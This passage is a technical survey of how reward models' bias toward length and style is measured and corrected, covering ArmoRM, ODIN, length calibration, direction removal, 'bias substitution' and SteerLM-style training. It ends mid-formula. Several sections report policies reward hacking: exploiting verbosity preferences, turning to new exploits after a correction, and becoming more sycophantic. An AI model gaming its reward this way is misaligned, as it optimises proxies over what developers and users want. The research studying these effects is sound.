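Steering vectors change a policy after training, but when the leakage comes from a reward model whose attribute scores rise together, developers can also try to separate the scores before training the policy. By the covariance law, training on a score changes every attribute that covaries with it, so developers try to produce, for example, a helpfulness score that no longer covaries with length. At least two of the methods below remove nearly all the correlation with length across a dataset but leave much of it among responses to the same prompt, where it affects training.

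### One output per attribute

A reward model usually starts as a language model without its output layer. For each prompt and response, the last layer produces a long list of numbers, h. A conventional reward model multiplies h by one set of weights to get a single score, while a multi-output model has a set of weights for each of k attributes:

rᵢ = wᵢ · h, for i = 1 to k

Training chooses the weights that minimize the squared difference between these scores and the raters' scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues used this method in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (June 2024) to build ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model that scores 19 attributes. Training on ratings keeps information that preference pairs lose, because a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

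Wang and colleagues kept the rest of the model fixed, so training amounted to 19 separate linear regressions on the same inputs. Nothing in this procedure discourages the scores from correlating. If raters gave longer responses higher marks for both helpfulness and correctness, the model's scores for both will also favor longer responses. The method relies on the ratings to distinguish the attributes, but raters often conflate them. Most of ArmoRM's scores correlated strongly with its verbosity score.

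*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether separate outputs keep correctness apart from verbosity. It pairs good and bad responses to the same prompt, each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted the correctness and verbosity scores that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a multi-output model from Nvidia, gave to the concise and detailed versions. Good responses had clearly higher correctness scores only on safety prompts, where one response typically refuses and the other complies. In math and code, the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily.

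The overlap alone doesn't show that verbosity affected the correctness score, because a model that cannot find a bug would also give both programs similar scores. The benchmark's accuracy figures help to distinguish the two problems. They show how often Nemotron favored the good response, where 50% is chance and "richer" means more detailed or more formatted:

| Prompts | Good response has richer style | Same style | Bad response has richer style |
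|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.2% | 75.4% | 52.1% |
| Math | 76.2% | 60.2% | 43.0% |
| Code | 69.0% | 60.5% | 48.5% |
| Harmful requests | 98.8% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 86.2% | 80.9% | 65.8% |

In math, Nemotron chose the correct solution only 60% of the time when the styles matched, so it was poor at detecting errors. Style also affected its accuracy, which ranged from 76% to 43% depending on which solution had the richer style. Liu and colleagues compare the scores of multi-output models element by element, so these figures do not isolate the correctness output.

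Nemotron was less sensitive to style than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-score model whose accuracy in math ranged from 88% to 28% depending on style. But Nemotron is also about 40 times larger, so its separate outputs may not be the reason. The multi-output reward model from Directional Preference Alignment had the opposite bias in math. It was right 44% of the time when the correct solution had the richer style and 63% when the incorrect one did.

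### Subtracting the verbosity score

ArmoRM combines its scores into one reward using weights that depend on the prompt. A small network, called the gate, calculates these weights, so that safety can count for more when a question is dangerous and helpfulness for more when it is a math problem. The weights cannot be negative, so they cannot cancel a preference for verbosity that all the scores share. Wang and colleagues therefore correct each score before combining them:

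rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ · (verbosity score)

They choose λᵢ so that the corrected score has a Spearman correlation of zero with the verbosity score on the UltraFeedback dataset. This correlation depends only on the order of the responses. Here is the correction for four invented responses:

| Response | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Corrected with λ = 0.5 | Corrected with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
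| B | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Spearman correlation with verbosity | | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0 |

For n responses without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S / (n³ − n), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. For responses A to D, the verbosity ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the helpfulness ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. With λ = 1, the corrected scores have ranks 2, 4, 1, 3, so S is 10 and the correlation is 1 − 60/60 = 0. The correction also changes the highest-scoring response from D to B.

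ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can identify the better of two responses. The single-score model that supplied its features scored 83.6. The two models differ in their outputs, the correction and the gate, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correction contributed. One of the largest gains was on a set of difficult chat prompts, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8%. That set favors any method that penalizes length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) points out that always choosing the shorter response would be right 90% of the time on that set and 60% of the time on RewardBench as a whole.

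The correction assumes that an ideal score would not correlate with verbosity, so it also removes some of the credit for useful detail. It leaves in place any bias that the verbosity score does not capture, such as a preference for an assertive tone.

### Why zero correlation is not enough

If a corrected score were independent of verbosity, knowing a response's verbosity would not help predict its score. Zero correlation only rules out an overall upward or downward trend. Suppose responses with verbosity 1, 2, 3 and 4 have corrected scores of 1, 3, 3 and 1. The correlation is zero across the whole dataset, but it is positive for a policy that mostly writes responses with verbosity 1 or 2, so that policy can still raise its reward by adding words.

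The correlation can also be zero across a dataset but nonzero within a single prompt, where it matters for training. In the worked example, suppose A and B answer one question while C and D answer another. The corrected scores are 2 and 4 for the first question and 1 and 3 for the second, so the wordier answer still scores higher on both.

Recombining the corrected scores can bring the correlation back. In the following invented example, the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and correctness 0.4 on a request for an explanation, and the reverse on a yes-or-no question:

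| Prompt | Response | Corrected helpfulness | Corrected correctness | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Short | −1 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Explanation | Long | +1 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Yes or no | Short | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Yes or no | Long | −1 | +1 | +0.2 |

Neither corrected score correlates with length across the four responses, but the combined reward correlates perfectly. ArmoRM's gate learns its weights from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. If raters tended to prefer longer responses, weights like these would predict their choices better than equal weights, so training could restore some of the length bias.

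Even fixed weights can cause this problem when the correction uses rank correlations. For four responses ordered by verbosity, the scores (2, 4, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 10, 2) each have a Spearman correlation of zero with verbosity, but their sum, (5, 5, 11, 5), has a correlation of 0.26. Pearson correlations of zero stay zero when scores are added with fixed weights, but can become nonzero when the weights change from prompt to prompt.

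### Separate heads for quality and length

Another approach is to remove the correlation while training the reward model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, published in February 2024, give the model two sets of output weights, or heads, one for quality and one for length. Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

- The preference loss is low when the two heads' combined score is higher for the response that raters preferred.
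- The length loss is |correlation of the quality score with length| − (correlation of the length score with length). It is lowest when the length head tracks the number of tokens and the quality head does not.
- The orthogonality loss is the absolute dot product of the two sets of weights, and is zero when they are perpendicular.

After training, developers discard the length head and use only the quality score as the reward. The length head is meant to capture the part of raters' choices that length explains, so the quality head can learn from the rest.

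The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 examples from the Open Assistant dataset. In 66% of the test pairs, raters had preferred the longer response. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from that share and the two accuracies above it:

| | Conventional reward model | ODIN's quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (Kendall) between reward and length | 0.422 | 0.008 |
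| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when raters preferred the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when raters preferred the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| Pairs in which the model favored the longer response | 78% | 73% |

The correlation almost disappeared, but the model's rankings changed much less. The quality head still scored the longer response higher in about 73% of pairs, more often than raters preferred it. When raters preferred the shorter response, the head scored the longer one higher more than half the time. This is probably because the length loss uses correlations over batches of responses to many prompts, whereas each test pair compares two responses to the same prompt.

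The quality score was still a better training reward than the conventional one. Eight college students compared responses from policies whose average response lengths were similar, and preferred those from the policies trained with ODIN. The orthogonality loss changed the accuracies in the table by less than one percentage point, although the researchers report that it improved the trained policies.

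*ODIN* requires a measurement of the unwanted attribute for every training response. Length is easy to measure, but a head for flattery would need flattery labels. If raters also rewarded formatting or confidence, the quality head can learn those preferences, because the length loss penalizes only the correlation between that head's output and length.

### Subtracting the length trend after training

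The method that Huang and colleagues published in September 2024 works on an existing reward model without retraining it. It needs only a collection of responses with their rewards and lengths. For each response, the method:

1. finds the responses closest to it in length (a third of the collection, in the larger experiments);
2. fits a straight line to their rewards, giving more weight to those closest in length;
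3. uses the line to estimate the typical reward at that length;
4. subtracts this estimate from the response's own reward.

It then repeats the fit with less weight on unusual rewards. Correcting 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor. Unlike ArmoRM's correction, which subtracts a fixed multiple of verbosity, this method can follow a curved trend. The corrected rewards average about zero at every length, which rules out the pattern of 1, 3, 3, 1 described earlier. But their spread can still depend on length. If long responses have more variable rewards than short ones, the highest-scoring of many samples will tend to be long.

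The method assumes that, on average, true quality does not depend on length. This is false, for example, when users ask for brief answers. Huang and colleagues therefore let developers multiply the subtracted trend by a constant. The best constant on RewardBench was 1.4, which penalizes long responses. This is expected on a benchmark where the shorter response is right 60% of the time. To choose the constant well, a developer has to know how quality and length should be related.

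Across 33 reward models, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023 and raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.9 points. Part of that gain probably comes from the benchmark's bias toward short responses. In four experiments with direct preference optimization, policies trained on calibrated rewards produced responses 15% to 24% shorter and had length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 7 to 10 points higher.

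The same procedure can remove the trend for other measurable features. Calibrating for Markdown formatting raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.9 points. Calibrating for formatting and length together raised it by 2.6 points, a smaller gain than from calibrating for length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two features are correlated.

In 2026, Fein and colleagues tested the calibration on five reward models. They fitted it on one set of AlpacaEval prompts and scored 64 responses to each of 512 other prompts. When they pooled all the prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. For three of the reward models, a preference for longer responses became a preference for shorter ones.

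On grade-school math questions, calibration had the opposite effect. The average absolute correlation within questions rose from 0.08 to 0.10, and all five reward models ended up favoring longer solutions. This may be because harder questions get both longer solutions and lower rewards. Reward would then fall with length in the pooled data, and subtracting that trend would add reward to long solutions even when a question's own solutions showed no such trend.

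### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues use a different correction, which works on the reward model's activations. As with a steering vector, they start from a difference of averages, here between the last-layer activations for verbose and concise versions of correct math solutions. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction p, which they call a linear probe. They then remove the part of each activation that lies along it:

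h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the model calculates its reward as w · h, the reward changes by −(p · h)(w · p). The size and sign of the change depend on w · p, which measures how much the reward relies on that direction. The correction can therefore reduce a preference for long responses in one reward model and a preference for short ones in another. The table shows how much more often each model identified the correct solution when it was verbose than when it was concise, in percentage points:

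| Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |

All five gaps shrank. In the four newer models, accuracy on concise solutions changed by less than one point. DeBERTa then scored 46% to 47% on both versions, slightly worse than chance, because its earlier success on verbose solutions had depended on length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

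Removing the direction reduced the average correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.08 to 0.01 on the math questions. These results are better than calibration's, although Fein and colleagues were comparing their own method with someone else's. They also built new probes from AlpacaEval responses instead of reusing the math probe, so a developer may need new examples for each kind of task.

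The method assumes that a single direction represents most of the bias. To check this, Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the verbose from the concise solutions by their activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another. The classifiers' scores fell from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the highest remaining score, so it evidently represents length along more than one direction.

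The method also worked for hedging. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterward, the change was under 4 points for every model.

Removing a direction from the reward model failed to isolate sycophancy. On one set of questions, removing a direction for agreement reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B favored a user's wrong answer over a correct one it had otherwise chosen, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often a user's correct answer fixed the model's own mistake, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The model seems to represent agreement with a correct user and agreement with a mistaken one in much the same way, so removing the direction reduced both.

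## When correcting one bias creates another

If developers remove a reward model's preference for length, training can still raise the reward through other features. If the reward model also favors a confident tone, for example, the new policy may write shorter responses that sound more certain. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call this bias substitution and argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the usual tests of reward models cannot detect it.

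### How a correction can change other features

Developers usually fit and test a correction on an audit distribution, such as a benchmark or a preference dataset. In the simplest version, they approximate the learned reward r as a weighted sum of measurable features and a remainder:

r = g₁f₁ + g₂f₂ + … + remainder

Suppose f₁ is length and f₂ is expressed confidence. The weights come from a regression on the audit distribution, and the correction subtracts the length term:

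r′ = r − g₁f₁

A new regression on the same responses would give length a weight of exactly zero and leave the weight on confidence unchanged. This follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence that the correction will work in training.

Training depends on the responses that the policy itself writes. By the covariance law, subtracting the length term changes the average of another feature by

change in the average of fⱼ ≈ −η · g₁ · Cov(f₁, fⱼ)

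where η is the size of the training step and the covariance is across the policy's own responses. If hedges and caveats make those responses longer, length and confidence have a negative covariance, so removing a reward for length raises confidence. The audit responses may come from other models and show no such correlation.

The formula does not contain g₂, so confidence can rise even if the reward model neither rewards nor penalizes it. In that case, the reward for length had been suppressing confidence, and the correction only removes that effect. Lamparth and colleagues describe a stronger process, in which training exploits a preference for confidence more heavily once length is no longer rewarded. This linear approximation does not capture that process.

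### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They look at the change in true reward, a perfect measure of what the developers want, and in other spurious features. A feature is spurious if, once the other features of an audit response are known, it gives no further information about that response's true reward.

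| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

An off-target change in either direction counts as leakage. A length correction that also made responses less flattering would be a contaminated success, although most developers would welcome it. The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution, so a correction fitted on human judgments may succeed where one fitted on a language model's judgments fails.

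### What audit scores cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Let r* be the true reward, and let B be any score that depends only on the joint distribution of (r, r′, r*, f₁, f₂, …) across the audit responses, such as ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs or style-controlled accuracy. Then there are four situations in which B has the same value but the outcomes differ. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every audit response.

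The proof is an example with three features: length, confidence and accuracy. The learned reward is their sum, and the true reward is accuracy alone. On the audit distribution, the features are independent and normally distributed, so the correction removes length and leaves confidence plus accuracy. Developers then use this reward to train four starting policies, whose responses have different correlations. With η = 1, the results are:

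| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit responses, the reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so every audit score is the same too. (The published proof uses slightly different numbers and a positive correlation between length and confidence. Confidence therefore falls in its substitution example, which still counts under the definition.)

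The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Audit scores can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under PPO.

The proof also requires the audit responses to come from a different distribution than the starting policy's. If they come from the starting policy, developers can estimate the effect of training by weighting each response in proportion to exp(ηr′). This estimate is unreliable when the trained policy often produces responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

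Scores based on rankings also don't measure the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving η. Subtracting a feature usually changes the spread of the rewards, so a correction can make training weaker or stronger without affecting ranking accuracy.

#### Measuring the trained policies

A second theorem shows that measurements of the two trained policies are enough to identify the outcome. The evaluator needs the change in true reward and the change in each spurious feature other than the target:

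ΔJ = mean of r*(corrected policy) − mean of r*(original policy)

Δⱼ = mean of fⱼ(corrected policy) − mean of fⱼ(original policy)

The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. It assumes that the rewards and features are bounded, that no feature duplicates another, and that the evaluator can measure the true reward and knows which features are spurious.

In practice, evaluators have only a proxy for the true reward and an incomplete list of features. At best, they can conclude that no substitution occurred among the features they measured. Averages also miss changes that cancel out. If half of the responses became much more confident and the other half became less confident by the same amount, the average change in confidence, Δⱼ, would be zero.

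### A length penalty in training

To see whether substitution occurs in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and prompts from UltraFeedback. They subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

They did four training runs with each of three values of λ. They then asked each model 1,000 TriviaQA questions and had it state the probability that its answer was right. A language model graded the answers.

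| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Share of right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

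At λ = 8, the changes in the first four rows were statistically significant compared with λ = 0. At λ = 4, only the drop in length was clearly significant. The sycophancy measure in the last row showed no consistent trend.

Lamparth and colleagues treat TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as a spurious feature, so the result at λ = 8 counts as harmful substitution. Their explanation is plausible because hedges add tokens and reward models often give hedged answers lower scores even when they are correct. But the classification depends on which test is used as the true reward. With MMLU, the same training runs would count as neutral substitution.

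The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points, and higher confidence for the other 4. A shift toward confident wording does not by itself explain the drop in accuracy. The researchers also did not check whether the reward model favored the more confident responses among those the trained policies wrote.

### Could the size of the penalty explain the accuracy loss?

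The penalty must have lowered accuracy in some way other than by weakening the reward model's influence. A large penalty might have weakened that influence, because GRPO normally divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses, so a larger penalty leaves less influence for everything else. But accuracy was 0.56 both before training and after training without a penalty, so this effect alone should have left it near 0.56. With the penalty, it fell to 0.41.

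That harm may have occurred because the penalty was larger than the bias it was meant to correct. Without a penalty, responses grew by only 12 tokens during training, perhaps because they were cut off at 256. Setting λ to 4 more than reversed this growth, shortening responses by 16 tokens and lowering accuracy by 4 points. Raising λ to 8 shortened responses by another 18 tokens, leaving them 22 tokens shorter than before training, and lowered accuracy by another 11 points. The loss of accuracy was clear only at this setting. Stated confidence rose by 2 points with each increase in λ, so it did not change in proportion to accuracy.

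Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying smaller corrections when the true reward falls. If one of them does better than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful. Here the full correction is λ = 8, and accuracy at half that strength, λ = 4, was no better than without a penalty. But training without a penalty had not lowered accuracy, so there was no lost accuracy for a smaller penalty to recover. The comparison therefore can't rule out that λ = 8 was too large.

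Shorter responses can be as accurate as longer ones. TriviaQA answers need only a few words, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that training on math problems often shortens responses at first without reducing accuracy. In such training, the reward usually depends on a correct answer. A fixed length penalty, by contrast, rewards cutting 20 tokens equally whether the answer is right or wrong. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes rescaling the reward instead of subtracting a fixed penalty, so that conciseness does not come at the expense of solving the task.

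Another possibility is that the heavily penalized models refused or failed to answer more often, which would count as an error. Lamparth and colleagues consider this unlikely but did not measure it.

The 95% confidence interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would give a much narrower interval, so the four runs must have differed greatly. The experiment is good evidence that a large length penalty can reduce accuracy in this 3-billion-parameter model. It doesn't show whether a penalty just large enough to offset the length bias would also reduce it, or whether larger models would react the same way. Testing more values of λ below 4 would help, as would testing an equally strong penalty on a feature unrelated to length or confidence.

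### Re-tests of two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two other corrections for length bias. Huang and colleagues' method subtracts the length trend, and Fein and colleagues' method removes a length direction from the reward model's activations. Subtracting the trend had nearly eliminated the correlation with length across prompts, but not among responses to the same prompt. The re-tests show how this affected which responses the reward models selected.

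Llama 3.2 1B wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model chose its favorite with and without the correction. The table gives the length-controlled win rate of the corrected choice on AlpacaEval prompts, where 50% means no difference, and the change in accuracy on grade-school math problems:

| Reward model | Win rate, trend subtracted | Win rate, direction removed | Math accuracy, trend subtracted (points) | Math accuracy, direction removed (points) |
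|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | −0.5 | +3.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | −3.6 | −0.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | +0.4 | −0.1 |

Subtracting the trend made choices on AlpacaEval significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two others. Removing the direction helped four models and hurt one, AllenAI-Llama-8B. That model had slightly preferred shorter responses to the same prompt (correlation −0.06). The correction brought the correlation to −0.01, but the selected responses got worse. The researchers tracked only length, so these failures could be either substitution or overcorrection.

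Most of the differences are small, and the length-controlled win rate varies with length. In earlier work that Lamparth and colleagues cite, one model's score ranged from 23% to 29% when it was told to write responses of different lengths. Lamparth and colleagues also used only one, untuned setting for subtracting the trend, and Lamparth and Fein had both helped develop the competing method. Huang and colleagues reported gains from training policies on the corrected rewards, which is a different test from selecting the best of 64 finished responses. The correction may help in one and not the other.

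### The link between length and sycophancy

Sycophancy is another feature that a length correction could affect. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, so an answer that endorsed the poster's behavior was probably sycophantic. A language model labeled 39% of the answers as endorsing the poster.

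Endorsing answers were on average 124.5 characters shorter than other answers (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjusting for the model and the post. This may be because explaining why someone was wrong takes more words than agreeing. If training preserved this pattern, a penalty on length would make endorsement more common.

The result depends on how one measures sycophancy. The same models also gave a one-word verdict in a separate query, and by that measure the difference in length was only 15 characters and not statistically significant. The two measures agreed for 72% of the answers. In the GRPO experiment, the length penalty did not clearly increase sycophancy, but that experiment tested whether the model gave up a correct answer under pressure, not whether it endorsed someone's behavior.

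Correcting one bias may also reduce another instead of increasing it. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which training a policy to exploit a reward model's preference for verbosity also made the policy more sycophantic. In such a case, correcting the length bias might also reduce sycophancy.

### Evidence from other corrections

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives a more direct example of substitution. After finding the exploits a policy had learned, the researchers retrained the reward model on pairs in which the preferred response had none of the known exploits and the other had at least one. They then trained a policy with the new reward model. The policy's scores on MindEval, a separate benchmark, rose at first and then fell while its reward kept rising. The exploits it learned were mostly different from the earlier ones.

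*HARVE* (2026) reports that reward hacking corresponds to several directions in a reward model's activations. This may explain why correcting one bias can create another, since removing only one direction would leave the others in place.

Few studies of corrections measure enough to detect substitution. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works and sorted them by their evidence:

- Five had at least one setting in which a measure of true reward fell. For two of these, the evidence comes from the re-tests above.
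- Twelve reported better responses from the corrected policy but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the true reward of a policy.

Of the twelve, three reported changes in length or refusals. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the policy's responses, although confidence is among the features a length correction is most likely to change.

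The corrections may have worked despite the missing measurements. *ODIN*, one of the twelve, reported better responses at matched lengths. When another group reimplemented the method, the corrected policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%. A third group found a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% with the correction and 19.0% without it. But that group's reimplementation may have been faulty, because the corrected policy also did worse than the model before training, which scored 17.0%.

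Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model on at least two starting policies from different model families, using best-of-N selection or a short training run. Developers would then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, along with a quality measure that does not depend on the reward model.

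## Separating attributes while training the policy

Even with a corrected reward model, a policy can raise its reward by changing attributes that nobody meant to change. Developers can also change how the policy learns, so that it changes one attribute on request and keeps the others steady. Some methods show the policy the desired scores or weights with each training example. Others penalize length, restrict the parameter updates or adjust the reward weights during training. Most improve control over the attributes they train on but do little to control attributes that nobody scores.

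### Learning from labeled responses

SteerLM, the best-known form of attribute-conditioned fine-tuning, has four steps:

1. Train a model on human ratings to predict a response's attribute scores.
2. Use that model to label a larger set of prompts and responses.
3. Fine-tune a language model to produce each response from its prompt and label.
4. Sample new responses from the fine-tuned model, label them and train again.

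For their HelpSteer experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter predictor for nine attributes and used its labels to fine-tune Llama 2 70B. They skipped the fourth step because it added little. By default, they asked the fine-tuned model for the maximum score of 4 on every attribute except creativity, humor and toxicity. That includes verbosity, so their main results don't show whether the model can be both helpful and brief.

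The third step is imitation. The model learns what text tends to follow a label, and the training never compares the requested scores with the scores of the model's own responses. SteerLM 2.0, which *HelpSteer2* describes, adds such a comparison. It samples several responses from the original SteerLM model and trains the policy toward the distribution that follows from Bayes' rule:

P(response | scores, prompt) ∝ P(scores | prompt, response) · P(response | prompt)

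A response gains probability if the reward model considers it likely to have the requested scores.

Imitation can also move a model far from its starting point, because the training responses come from existing datasets rather than from the model. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its reimplementation of SteerLM drifted from the original fine-tuned model and reached a very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Drift that large could change many unlabeled attributes. However, the paper proposes a competing method, and its reimplementation differed from the original SteerLM.

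In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved the labels into pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's activations into separate features, to define 844 groups of features. They then marked a selection of these groups as present or absent in each segment of the training text. A separate encoder passes the marks to a 3-billion-parameter model, and the text cannot alter them. Because groups can be marked absent, an operator can rule out a feature as well as request one, which might reduce leakage. But the model also predicts which features the next segment will contain, and this could bring back features that usually accompany the requested one. They found stronger steering than with prompts or activation methods on comparable open models, without a loss of fluency, but this doesn't establish whether other features stayed the same.

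### Requesting a level of one attribute

Controllable Preference Optimization follows labeled fine-tuning with a stage that compares responses. Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on data that included labels such as "Helpfulness:5". They then used 120,000 pairs of responses and chose the better one in each pair by a score that depends on the request:

score = ω₁g₁ + ω₂g₂ + … + ωₘgₘ

gᵢ = −λᵢ |pᵢ − cᵢ| if the user requests level cᵢ for attribute i

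gᵢ = pᵢ if the user does not mention attribute i

Here pᵢ is the response's rating on attribute i, and ω and λ are weights. Suppose a user requests a harmlessness of 5 and does not mention helpfulness, with both ω at 0.5 and λ at 1. A response rated 5 for harmlessness and 2 for helpfulness scores 0 + 1 = 1. A response rated 4 on both scores higher, at −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, because missing the requested level only lowers the score and does not rule the response out.

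GPT-4 graded the trained models from 1 to 10. The helpfulness test used general questions, the honesty test looked for hallucinations, and the harmlessness test used 200 jailbreak prompts:

| Training and label | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 |
| Ordinary DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 |
| Controllable, Helpfulness:5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 |
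| Controllable, Honesty:5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 |
| Controllable, Harmlessness:5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 |

Each label gave the best result on its own attribute, so the control works. But with the harmlessness label, helpfulness was 3.0 points lower and honesty 2.3 points lower than with the label meant for each. The helpfulness test consists mostly of ordinary questions on subjects such as writing, math and science, which an assistant can answer without harming anyone, so the task itself doesn't explain a 3.0-point loss.

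Guo and colleagues' headline result, 7.69, averages the best score from each label (7.11, 8.66 and 7.30). To achieve it, a system would have to identify the kind of prompt it had received and choose the label accordingly. With one label for all prompts, the best average was 6.71, the same as for a variant of DPO without labels.

### Trading helpfulness against verbosity

Directional Preference Alignment conditions the policy on preference weights, and Wang, Lin and colleagues tested it on helpfulness and verbosity. They trained a reward model with an output for each attribute, then trained Mistral-7B in four rounds. In the first round, a SteerLM model supplied 80 responses per prompt with varied scores, because the starting policy had not been trained to respond to preference weights. In each later round, they drew five sets of weights for every prompt, sampled 16 responses for each set and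 kept the response with the highest weighted sum of attribute scores. They fine-tuned on these responses, mixing in about 15% original data to limit forgetting.

The weights ranged from (1, 0), which counts only helpfulness, to (0.71, −0.71), which penalizes verbosity as strongly as it rewards helpfulness. On 2,000 test prompts, changing the weights moved the model smoothly between longer and shorter responses. The model achieved better combinations of high helpfulness and low verbosity than SteerLM or a DPO model with the same starting point.

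This comparison favors the new method because the reward model that selected its training responses also graded the results. When GPT-4 Turbo graded the results instead, the method still beat SteerLM but only roughly matched DPO. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and their reward model rank responses differently.

SteerLM may also have been at a disadvantage. For each of five verbosity levels, the researchers requested the highest helpfulness score found with that level anywhere in the UltraFeedback dataset. That combination may not be attainable for every prompt, and SteerLM can respond unpredictably when it isn't.

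Because weights express only a trade-off, users who want more helpful responses of the same length would have to find the right negative weight on length for each prompt by trial and error.

### A length penalty inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the correction into the training loss. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, ordinary DPO minimizes −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and

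m = β log[π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)]

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy, and β controls how strongly training keeps them close. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The length-regularized version is

loss = −log σ(m + α(|y₁| − |y₂|))

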